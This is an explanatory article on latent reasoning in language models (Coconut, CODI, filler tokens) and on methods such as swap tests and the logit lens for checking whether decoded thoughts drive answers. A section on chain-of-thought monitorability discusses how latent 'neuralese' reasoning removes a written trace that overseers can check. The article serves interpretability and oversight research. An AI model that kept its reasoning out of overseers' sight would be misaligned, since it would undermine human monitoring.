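# Decoding latent thoughts into words, and testing whether the model uses what is decoded

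## Latent thoughts, filler tokens, and information that is present but unused

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors, without writing the steps down. Some models do it by feeding a vector back in as input at the point where an ordinary model would write a word. Others do useful computation at the positions of meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. In both cases the visible text contains no reasoning, so researchers have to examine the vectors to learn how the model reached its answer. On arithmetic problems, they often find the intermediate results of the calculation there, but the model may not have used those results to produce its answer. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in determining whether it did.

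### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, an embedding table turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer (the "unembedding" matrix) converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The model picks a token, appends it to the text and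 repeats the process.

Information moves between positions only through attention. At position $i$, an attention head computes a query vector from the hidden state and compares it with a key vector at each position $j \le i$. A better match gives a larger weight $A_{ij}$. The head then forms the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of the value vectors at those positions, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Keys and values are linear functions of the hidden states at their positions.

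Because a position can't attend to later ones, its keys and values never change once the model has computed them, so software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them. The cache also matters for studying hidden reasoning, because once the model has moved past a position, only that position's stored keys and values and whatever the model passed on as the next input can affect later text.

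A single pass through a model's layers allows only a fixed number of sequential operations; GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers. Written chain of thought gets around this limit by making the model, in effect, deeper. To compute (3 + 5) × 2, a model can first write "3 + 5 = 8", and the 8 then enters the first layer on the next pass as an ordinary token. But to write each token, the model must reduce a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to one choice from the vocabulary.

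### Coconut: the hidden state as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed that reduction. In their method, Coconut (short for "Chain of Continuous Thought"), the model reads the question and then a special marker that opens latent mode. Coconut takes the final-layer hidden state $h$ at the marker and uses it directly as the next input embedding. An ordinary model would send $h$ through the output layer, pick a token and look up that token's embedding. Processing $h$ produces a new final hidden state, which becomes the next input, and this repeats until a closing marker returns the model to text. Each hidden state fed back as input is a latent thought, which Hao and colleagues call a continuous thought. They fix the number of thoughts in advance; a classifier that decided when to stop worked about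 as well.

A model trained only on token embeddings will not use such vectors well without further training, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. Suppose a problem's written solution is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. The model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage, they replace the first step with latent thoughts (two per step, for arithmetic), and the model has to write the remaining steps. They then replace the second step too, so the model must produce 6 × 4 = 24 with no written step to copy the 4 from. After three replacement stages the model has six latent thoughts, and a final stage keeps these six and removes any remaining reasoning text from longer problems.

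The training loss covers only the text that follows the thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains thoughts to help predict later text, not to compress the steps they replaced. No term in the loss specifies what each thought should contain, so if the 4 turns up in a particular vector, the model learned to put it there in training and could just as well have learned an encoding that no reader would recognize.

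GPT-2, a small model, got 34.1% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8k right when it used six latent thoughts. It scored 16.5% when trained to answer at once and 42.9% when trained to write out its steps. Training in stages was essential, since a model that went straight to the final stage scored 14.4%, no better than one with no reasoning.

### CODI: distilling a written chain

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the feedback loop but replaced the staged training, because they suspected that a model forgets between stages and that errors at one stage carry over into the next. CODI trains one set of weights on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. In the student task, it sees the same question, runs through six latent thoughts and gives the answer directly. Training minimizes a weighted sum $\alpha T + \beta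 S + \gamma D$, where $T$ and $S$ are the ordinary prediction losses of the teacher and student tasks, and $D$ is a distillation term that links the two tasks.

The distillation term applies at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". It penalizes the absolute difference between the teacher's and student's hidden states at every layer, holding the teacher's states fixed so that only the student's are adjusted. The trainers chose the colon because it comes immediately before the answer, and in the teacher task its hidden states have already drawn on the whole written chain through attention. A student that reproduces those states without the text must get the equivalent information from the question and its six thoughts, since it has no other source.

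Two details of CODI's method affect later attempts to decode its latent thoughts. Shen and colleagues omit the final written step from the teacher's chain, because the teacher could otherwise copy that step's result straight to the colon, and the student would learn to imitate the copying. Keeping the step lowered accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%. They also pass each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back into the model. Coconut feeds the final layer's output back unchanged, but in CODI the output and the next input differ, so a claim to have decoded a latent thought should specify which of the two vectors was decoded.

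With GPT-2, CODI scores 43.7%, close to the 44.1% of a model that writes out its reasoning. The gap is wider with the larger Llama 3.2 1B, at 55.6% against 61.6%. Without the distillation term, which trains the match at the colon, CODI's score with GPT-2 falls to 24.5%, so most of the benefit comes from that match.

Papers differ on what this training requires of the latent thoughts. Shen and colleagues interpret Coconut's loss as pushing the thoughts to behave like the deleted text, a stronger claim than Hao and colleagues make. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI as aligning student and teacher "at specific reasoning steps", which would give individual thoughts a target. But CODI's loss has no targets for individual thoughts. It constrains the six thoughts jointly, through their effect on the colon and on the answer, and doesn't specify what each one should contribute.

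### Filler and pause tokens

A filler token is a symbol, usually a dot, that sits between the question and the answer and has no bearing on the problem. Its embedding is always the same, so it carries no information about the problem. But the transformer still runs all its layers at the token's position, called a filler position, and attention can bring in information from the question. The hidden states at that position can hold whatever the layers compute there.

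*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) shows how filler dots could help a model compute an answer. In its main task, 3SUM, the model receives a list of digit tuples and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. In the intended solution, each dot attends to one pair of inputs and holds their sum. In the next layer, each dot checks for a third input that cancels its sum, and the answer position then checks whether any dot has a match. A four-layer transformer trained from scratch solved lists of twelve perfectly with dots and scored 66%, close to chance, without them. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without dots, and learning to use the dots required training data that also contained written solutions with the same pair-by-pair structure.

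The main difference from latent thoughts is that the model processes all the dots in this scheme in parallel. In Coconut, the second thought starts at the bottom layer with the finished output of the previous pass, so six thoughts require six consecutive passes. A hundred dots add a hundred positions where the model can compute, but the longest sequence of operations is still set by the number of layers. Pfau and colleagues explain in formal terms that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that a constant-depth circuit can solve. Any polynomial number of filler tokens leaves them in that class, but a long enough written chain takes them out of it.

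*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used a trainable filler token, called the pause token. The model learns the token's embedding, but that embedding is still identical in every problem. A model that has read $K$ tokens normally has $K$ hidden vectors per layer to use in producing the next token, and adding $M$ pauses gives it $K + M$. A one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when pauses were included in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but improved much less reliably when they were included only in fine-tuning.

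Hao and colleagues ran what is probably the closest comparison between latent thoughts and pause tokens. They trained GPT-2 on the Coconut curriculum with pause tokens in place of latent thoughts, and it reached 24.1% on GSM8k, compared with 34.1% with latent thoughts. On this task, some of Coconut's advantage over an immediate answer comes from the curriculum and the extra positions, and some comes from feeding hidden states back as inputs.

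Filler tokens also help some models that were not trained to use them. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that two large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do better with dots.

### The missing written trace

Written reasoning was a way to make models more capable, and its value for oversight was a by-product. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a person or a second model can check a chain of thought for signs of an intent to misbehave. They call the method imperfect, since it misses some misbehavior, and possibly fragile, since developers' choices could make it unusable. Latent thoughts rule it out by design, since the reasoning is not written out. Filler tokens are text, but as Pfau and colleagues point out, a judge who sees only the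 dots can learn nothing about the reasoning from them.

The question became more pressing in September 2026. Hashim's (2026) *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. News headlines included Chivers's (2026) *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*. "Neuralese" is the popular name for reasoning that is fed back into a model as vectors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, nobody knows how to read these vectors.

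Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied small models on school arithmetic and often recovered complete reference solutions from the latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI models that had answered correctly. Their models were GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama, and the largest model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* has four billion parameters. It is unknown how far such results carry over to frontier systems.

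### "Decodable" and "used"

A value is decodable if a stated readout (any method that turns a hidden state into a word, number or label) recovers it at a rate above a stated baseline. The model uses the value if changing it in the hidden state, while leaving the prompt alone, changes the answer in the way the new value implies. Similarly, a visitor can decode a card on a kitchen wall by reading 180 °C off it, but to test whether the cook uses the card, the visitor has to swap in one that reads 160 °C and check the oven setting.

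Suppose a model is computing (3 + 5) × 2. If a readout recovers the intermediate result, 8, from a hidden state, then the 8 is decodable. If a researcher replaces the 8 with a 9 in that state and the model answers 18, the model was using it. An answer of 41 would show only that the replacement disturbed something. A value can be decodable but unused because whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until another layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues note, and later layers may not read it.

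This distinction, together with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's advice to establish that latent tokens are necessary before analyzing them, gives an order of work:

1. Check the need. Cut the latent thoughts short or take out the filler, and see whether the answers change. They may not: on an easy version of 3SUM, Pfau and colleagues' filler-trained model reached 100% with 2% of its dots.
2. Apply a readout to the hidden states at the positions that matter, and record what comes out.
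3. Run controls, meaning the same readout in places where a hit would be an accident. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, for example, searched each problem's latent thoughts for the solutions to other problems.
4. Patch. Replace the hidden state with one from a run on a different problem, where the value is different, and compare the new answer with the one that the new value predicts.
5. Interpret the outcome, including the awkward cases in which the answer changes to something that neither value predicts, or does not change at all.

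## First check: does the answer depend on the latent positions at all?

Before decoding any latent thoughts, it makes sense to tamper with them and see whether the answers change.

An answer may depend on the content of the latent thoughts, meaning whatever in the vectors differs between problems, or only on the positions being there. In the second case, the model might do useful computation at those positions regardless of which vectors it receives, as with filler dots, or it might have learned to answer after six vectors of a familiar kind. One test usually can't distinguish these possibilities, but two or three together can.

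### Removing, shortening, swapping and replacing

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the thoughts the model produces for it, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ the probability of an answer $y$ given both. Removal compares this with $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, where the model gets no thoughts. The experimenter inserts the marker that closes latent mode right after the question, so the model has to answer immediately. If the answers stay the same, the thoughts weren't necessary. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost information, or it may be failing because in training it never had to answer without thoughts.

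Early stopping removes latent thoughts gradually, by inserting the closing marker after one thought, then after two, and so on. This shows how many thoughts the model must generate before its answer stops changing.

Swapping compares $p(y \mid x, z)$ with $p(y \mid x, z')$, where $z'$ are the thoughts the same model produced for a different question. The number of vectors stays the same and they resemble those the model normally produces, so a fall in accuracy suggests that their content matters. A constant replacement uses the same sequence of thoughts for every question, so the sequence can't carry information about the particular question. Random vectors with the same norm (length) as real thoughts also help test whether any vector would work.

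Swapping the vectors leaves the latent positions in place, so a model could still use those positions as pause tokens without using the vectors it receives. An unchanged answer shows that the answer doesn't need the vectors passed from step to step, but it may still depend on computation at those positions. The test is uninformative for filler dots, because they all have the same embedding and swapping them changes nothing.

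### Early stopping on logic puzzles and arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the early-stopping test on their GPT-2 and Llama versions of Coconut and CODI, each of which uses six latent thoughts. They ended latent mode after zero to five thoughts and compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts that produces the six-thought answer. The stable match is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes. If a model answers 12, 15, 24, 20, 24, 24 and 24 after zero to six thoughts, its first match is two and its stable match is four. The six-thought answer may be right or wrong, so both measures track how much the answer depends on the latent thoughts rather than how accurate it is.

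On GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8k with solutions written as equations, the answers depended on the latent thoughts. With GPT-2, the stable match came on average after 69% of the thoughts for Coconut and 54% for CODI. With Llama, the figures were 23% and 38%. The standard deviations all exceed 30 percentage points, so the share of thoughts needed varied widely between problems. Anyone who plans to decode the thoughts can therefore select the problems on which the answer settles late.

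The other two datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, are logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Max is a vumpus and that each vumpus is a brimpus, then ask whether Max belongs to a category further along the chain. The latent models reached a stable match after 4% of their thoughts in one case and less than 1% in all the others, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps. PrOntoQA's answers are only true or false, so an answer given without thoughts could match by luck half the time, but luck can't explain a match on nearly every problem.

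Dilgren and Wiegreffe offer a possible explanation for PrOntoQA. Every puzzle in it can be solved by moving, at each fork, to the category that leads to the most further categories, which amounts to choosing the name that occurs most often in the prompt. If Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and vumpus leads to two categories and lorpus to one, this rule gives vumpus. A model could plausibly count names while it reads the question. In arithmetic, each step uses the result of the one before, which can't be found by counting words in the question. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that the models use the counting rule, and they report no such rule for ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed as a harder test of search.

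The result undercuts an earlier interpretation of decoded thoughts. Hao and colleagues had projected Coconut's thoughts on such puzzles onto the vocabulary and proposed, from the probabilities of the candidate categories, that the model explores several paths at once. The readout may well be accurate, but the model gives almost the same answers without the thoughts. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow, it might search while it reads the question, or search in the thoughts when it has them and manage without them when it doesn't. Removing the thoughts therefore shows that they are unnecessary, but the model may still use them when they are present.

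Adding latent thoughts doesn't seem to help much. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut models trained with 6, 9, 12, 15 and 21 thoughts had accuracies between 31.3% and 33.5%, with no upward trend. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* intervenes on Coconut and CODI one step at a time, and also concludes that the steps have different roles and don't behave like uniform extra depth.

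### A baseline with the same weights

Papers that introduce a latent model usually compare it with a model fine-tuned only on questions and answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latent thoughts, because the two models are also trained differently. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with GPT-2, Coconut gets 98.0% on ProsQA and the no-reasoning model gets 76.0%. But Coconut also learned from written solutions that the other model never saw, and it made 50 passes over the training data while the other model made 25. Either difference could have made Coconut's weights better at these puzzles, whether or not it gets any latent thoughts at test time.

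Cywiński and colleagues removed this confound by training one model to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts, depending on control tokens in the prompt. The three modes share the same weights and training, so a gap between the immediate and latent modes comes from what happens when the model runs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who adopted the method, report that CODI with Llama 3.2 1B scores 36.7% on GSM8k with immediate answers, 41.6% with latent thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. Latent thoughts therefore add 4.9 points, whereas Shen and colleagues had reported a gain of 24.7 points over a separately trained no-reasoning model.

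Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained twelve such models. On the puzzles, the latent and immediate modes never differ by more than 0.4 points. Coconut with GPT-2 scores 94.2% on ProsQA in both, so the 22-point advantage disappears entirely. Their results on GSM8k-Aug are harder to read:

| Model | Immediate | Latent | Written | Latent, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% | 33.1% |
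| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% | 42.2% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% | 56.0% |

For CODI with Llama, the thoughts lower accuracy by 2.4 points here, whereas Cywiński and colleagues found a gain. That difference is about 32 of the 1,319 test problems and could be chance. A bigger concern is that the models trained without the three modes, shown in the last column, are 6 to 22 points more accurate at latent reasoning in every row. Practice at answering immediately may have taught the three-mode models to do without thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also kept the checkpoint with the best balance across the modes, which may not be the best one for latent reasoning.

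So the three-mode comparison is fair within one model, but it can't show that the original model's thoughts have no effect. Early stopping tests the original model directly, though it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. On the puzzles, both tests support the same conclusion. On arithmetic, early stopping shows that the original models' answers depend on the thoughts, but how much accuracy the thoughts add is still unsettled.

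People who train their own latent models can include better controls from the start. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a no-reasoning model on the same sequence of increasingly hard problems as the latent model, which isolates the effect of the curriculum. It also trains a latent model at full difficulty from the beginning, which shows how much the latent thoughts help without the curriculum.

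Another control is to train the model with pause tokens in place of the thoughts, as Hao and colleagues did. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), which proposes its own training method, reports that this lowered a three-billion-parameter model's score by 11.3%. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with pause tokens but only 45.3% with thoughts from a version of the method without its third training stage, so an answer can depend on thoughts that make it worse.

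### Swapping thoughts between exam questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, applied the swap test to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on PrOntoQA and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. For each question, the model produced either five latent thoughts, as in Coconut, or a written chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues then swapped these at random between questions and had the model answer from the swapped reasoning. They measured accuracy and the inconsistency rate, the share of questions on which the answer changed after the swap.

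| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Written: inconsistency | Latent: accuracy before and after | Latent: inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

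Borrowed written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while borrowed latent thoughts changed it by at most 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning on its own.

LLaMA 3 changed its answer on 17.9% of the questions (the inconsistency rate) but ended with the same accuracy, so about as many answers became right as became wrong. The thoughts therefore had some influence, which accuracy alone would not show, but their content wasn't helping the model get questions right.

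The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than "placeholders" in general. The models learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it was unnecessary, and they had little reason to learn to put anything useful in the vectors. MMLU also asks largely for knowledge, with few chains of calculation. The contrast with written reasoning probably overstates the difference too, because a written chain tends to end by favoring one option, and a chain from another question will often favor the wrong one. (LLaMA 2's 75.2% with written reasoning is also suspicious. It is the oldest of the four models, and its score is identical to Qwen's and well above LLaMA 3's.)

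A swap might change little because the borrowed vectors are almost identical to the originals, so the model's input barely changes. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* plotted Coconut's thoughts for different problems and found that they converge to nearly the same points after two steps. This similarity doesn't suggest that the thoughts are useful, since vectors that barely vary between problems can't easily carry much information about any one of them. But the distance between the original and borrowed thoughts is worth measuring before interpreting an unchanged score.

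### Answers that need the positions but not their content

Experiments on visual latent reasoning separate positions from content most clearly. In this approach, a vision-language model learns thoughts that resemble image features. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined Render-of-Thought (RoT), which is trained to produce thoughts that match the features of written solutions rendered as images. They ran the same tests on DLR-SFT, which draws its thoughts from a finite set of codes, and on their own model, also called CALR. All figures are accuracies on the same 300 problems from GSM8k-Aug.

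| What the answer stage receives | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and its own thoughts | 43% | 53% | 64.3% |
| Question and another problem's thoughts | 42% | 53% | 1.4% |
| Question and a constant sequence | 43% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Question and random vectors | 1% | 52% | 1.7% |
| Question only | 1% | 51% | 0.8% |
| Its own thoughts, question hidden | 2% | 1% | 61.9% |

RoT needs vectors of the right sort in its latent positions, but it hardly matters which problem they came from. Accuracy falls from 0.43 to 0.01 when the thoughts are removed or replaced with random vectors. With thoughts from an unrelated problem, accuracy is 0.42 and 98% of the answers are unchanged, and with a constant sequence it stays at 0.43. The removal test alone would suggest that RoT reasons in its thoughts. Wei and colleagues call them interchangeable control signals.

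The collapse to 1% therefore looks like a reaction to unfamiliar input. For comparison, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B gets 26.2% on the full test set after fine-tuning to answer without thoughts. The decoding results are consistent with the swap test. When Wei and colleagues passed RoT's thoughts to a decoder that reads text from image features, it recovered about 1% of the arithmetic steps, no more than when they compared its output with the solution to a different problem.

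DLR-SFT shows why these tests are needed. No change to its thoughts lowers accuracy by more than two points, while hiding the question lowers it to 1%, so the model answers from the question. Yet the same decoder recovers 53% of the problem's arithmetic steps from the thoughts, against 13% when they are compared with another problem's steps. A researcher who only decoded the thoughts would report that the model carries out the intermediate steps there, and would not know that the answer doesn't depend on them.

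CALR provides an example of a positive result. During training, Wei and colleagues sometimes hid the question from the stage that produces the answer, so the model had to learn to answer from its latent thoughts. After this training, swapping in thoughts from another problem reduces accuracy to 1.4%, even when the model can still see the right question. These figures come from the model's own developers, but they show that the swap test can detect dependence on content when it exists.

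Other visual reasoners look more like RoT or DLR-SFT. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced the latent thoughts of four of them (LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR) with uninformative dummies, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. This shows that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but it doesn't show whether the positions matter, because the dummies still occupy them.

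### When to go on to decoding

The swap test should determine whether the answer depends on the latent positions, with removal as a supplement. Both tests should use the same model, dataset and prompt format as the decoding, because a model that depends on its latent positions for GSM8k-Aug may not depend on them for PrOntoQA. It also helps to run the swapping code with each question's own stored thoughts. If any answers change, the code has a bug.

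If swapping changes the answers and lowers accuracy, decoding is worth doing, even if removal changes nothing. In that case the model uses the thoughts when it has them and can work from the question alone when it doesn't. The best place to start is with the problems that early stopping picked out and the thoughts that come before the stable match. Because a whole-thought swap replaces everything in the vectors at once, finding which value mattered requires patching a single decoded value. Patching and removal can also give different results, since a model that still sees the question may recompute what it lost.

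If removing the latent positions lowers accuracy but swapping the vectors fed back to the model doesn't, as with RoT, the answer doesn't depend on any value decoded from those vectors. The positions may still help in the way filler positions do. In that case, the hidden states to decode are the ones that the layers above compute at those positions from the question.

If neither test changes the answers, there is no reason to decode the thoughts to explain those answers. A hit would still show that the model computed the value, or copied it from the question, and left it in the vector. That can be worth knowing, for instance to find out what a model can work out. But as with DLR-SFT, it would be a mistake to present the hit as the model's reasoning.

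## Reading a latent thought with the logit lens

If the swap test shows that a model's answers depend on its latent thoughts, the next step is to find out what those thoughts contain. The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector the model never turned into a word. It needs no training.

### From a vector to a list of tokens

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the formula in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The lens computes a score, or logit, for every token and applies softmax:

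$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h)\,W_U\big)$$

Norm is the normalization the model applies before its output layer, which brings $h$ to a standard scale. The multiplication takes the dot product of the normalized state with each token's vector, so tokens whose vectors point the same way as $h$ tend to score high. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The researcher then lists the $k$ most probable tokens.

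Suppose hidden states have only two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors "8" = (1, 0), "16" = (0, 1) and "the" = (−1, 0). Without the normalization, the scores for $h$ = (2, 1) are 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which give probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The top token is "8", and a top-two list also includes "16".

Root-mean-square normalization would first divide both entries of $h$ by 1.58, which would change the probabilities to 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05. The order is the same here, but "8" has a smaller lead. Real models usually also multiply each entry by a learned factor, which can change the order.

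Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reported the 8 and the 16 in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They gave a CODI model a problem about a team that starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, after which each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The lens decoded 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. On 1,000 prompts built from 20 templates, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at those positions, even when the model answered incorrectly. The final answer did not appear in the latent vectors, which they attribute to the missing last step in CODI's training solutions. They call the lens results suggestive but not causal.

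### Why the output layer can read other vectors

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), which applied it to the intermediate layers of GPT-2 on ordinary text. The early layers often gave nonsense, the middle layers gave plausible guesses at the next word, and the later layers refined them. The post suggests that this works because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and because a common training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. Both encourage the layers to keep using the same coordinates.

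The post points out, however, that a model could rotate its vectors between layers and still perform exactly the same computation, and the lens would no longer work. In the toy case, rotating (2, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2), which makes "16" the most probable token, with a probability of about 0.71. A later layer could undo the rotation and recover the 8, but the lens would have returned a wrong number, which is harder to notice than gibberish.

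The logit lens may also be unreliable on latent thoughts because training never scores the words that the output layer would produce at latent positions. The thoughts of Coconut and CODI may be readable only because both models also learn from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their own decoding results could be an artifact of this training, and that the lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Cywiński and colleagues have the same concern about models that learn latent reasoning by reinforcement learning, without written solutions to imitate.

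### Choices that create or hide a hit

Whether researchers find a hit depends on where they look, including which layer they read, and on what counts as a match. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the readout at the final layer is the word the model would have written at that position if it had been reasoning in text. Earlier layers are less reliable. Rai and colleagues report that in the language model BLOOM, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often the input token. At a latent position the input is the previous thought, so a hit in an early layer may be left over from the previous step.

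Reading only the final layer would still be a mistake. Later positions get their information through keys and values, which the model computes from the state entering each layer. An intermediate result could appear in a middle layer, reach the answer through attention, and no longer be visible in the final layer. But searching every layer makes accidental matches more likely, because twelve layers and seven vectors give 84 lists to search instead of seven.

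Averaging over layers hides how the probability varies between them. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a chain of modular arithmetic and reported a layer-averaged probability of 0.36 to 0.71 for the intermediate value across the six latent positions. An average of 0.36 could mean that every layer gives the value moderate probability, or that one layer gives it almost all the probability and the others almost none.

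A model with six latent thoughts produces seven final-layer vectors, one at the opening marker and one at each latent position, and it feeds back only the first six. No later computation uses the seventh, which comes from the last latent position, because attention uses the states that enter the final layer and not its output. In several of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut examples, the answer to the problem ranks first in the readout of this seventh vector. The model can't have copied the answer from that vector, but it may have taken it from an earlier layer at the same position.

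With CODI, the researcher also has to choose whether to read a thought before or after the small network that transforms it for the next pass. Shen and colleagues read it before, as do Dilgren and Wiegreffe, because the output layer normally receives hidden states in that form. The network could discard a value that was readable before it, or make an unreadable value readable, but it can't add information about the problem because the hidden state is its only input. Shen and colleagues report that removing the network lowers the accuracy of CODI with GPT-2 by only 1.2 points, but the network may still change which values are readable.

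A small $k$, the number of top tokens accepted from each list, reduces accidental matches but misses values that rank just below the cutoff. Suppose each of seven lists held ten different numbers, drawn at random from 1 to 100. The chance that a particular number appears in at least one list would be $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 52%. If each list held only one number, the chance would be about 7%. Real lists also contain words, which lowers the chance of an accidental match, but school problems use small numbers far more often than large ones, which raises it.

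The same $k$ can also be strict for one model and loose for another. For three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four arithmetic models, the top ten tokens cover at least 90% of the probability on the median problem. For the fourth, CODI with Llama, it takes the top 5,000 tokens to cover as much.

*Lapras* (2026), a paper on latent reasoning about time series, measures this spread as an effective number of tokens, $2^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy of the readouts in bits. The first toy readout has an entropy of 0.93 bits, so its effective number is 1.9. *Lapras* reports an effective number of about 22 for six latent thoughts on one time-series problem, and interprets this as evidence that each thought keeps several possible continuations open. This may be right, but the readout would also be spread out if the vector didn't line up with the vocabulary. The same alternative explanation applies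 to Coconut's readouts, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a search over several paths.

For arithmetic, ignoring everything except numbers in the readout removes clutter, but it can make a weak signal look strong. If "8" has a probability of 0.02, "16" has 0.01 and words account for the other 0.97, then rescaling over the two numbers gives "8" a probability of 0.67. A researcher who restricts the readout to numbers should also report the original probability.

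Finally, the lens scores single tokens, but many numbers take more than one token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use the first nonzero integer token to represent the whole number, so a "5" counts as a hit for 0.5. This catches some values that requiring an exact match would miss, but the same "5" would also count as a hit for 5.

Other expected values do not appear in the readout. In a problem about watermelons, the reference solution uses 30/100 for 30%, but Coconut's readout contains only "30", and the search for the solution fails. In a problem about recycling, the expected 21 is missing, but "210" and "2100" appear near the end. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the lens may be distorting a 21 that is present, or that the model may have computed (6 + 15) × 4 in one step without storing 21 separately.

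### How often the expected values turn up

Shen and colleagues made an early claim that latent thoughts are readable. They took the problems CODI answered correctly and looked for the reference solution's intermediate results among the top five tokens. The results matched 97.1% of the time for problems with one step, 83.9% for two steps and 75.0% for three. They don't report how often the same search would succeed by chance. Because they left out the problems CODI got wrong, the figures can't show whether the steps are easier to find when the answer is right.

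Shen and colleagues also tested whether the decoded words capture everything CODI learned. They trained GPT-2 to write out the decoded intermediate results as its reasoning, and it scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the operators included, against CODI's 43.7%. They conclude that CODI learns more than the intermediate results. But the extra information may not be in the thoughts, because CODI also trains on written solutions.

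Dilgren and Wiegreffe's harder test was to find a complete solution with its steps in a possible order. In one of their problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to work out how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

Their backtracking search lists the top ten tokens of every vector and works backward from the 70. It looks for the 30 and the 40, then for a 10 and a 3 at positions before the 30 and a 5 and an 8 at positions before the 40. In Coconut with GPT-2, the first vector has 3 and 10 near the top of its list, and the second has 30 at the top. The fourth has 5 and 8 near the top, and the fifth has 40 at the top, so the search succeeds. It ignores operators because the lens rarely finds them in these models.

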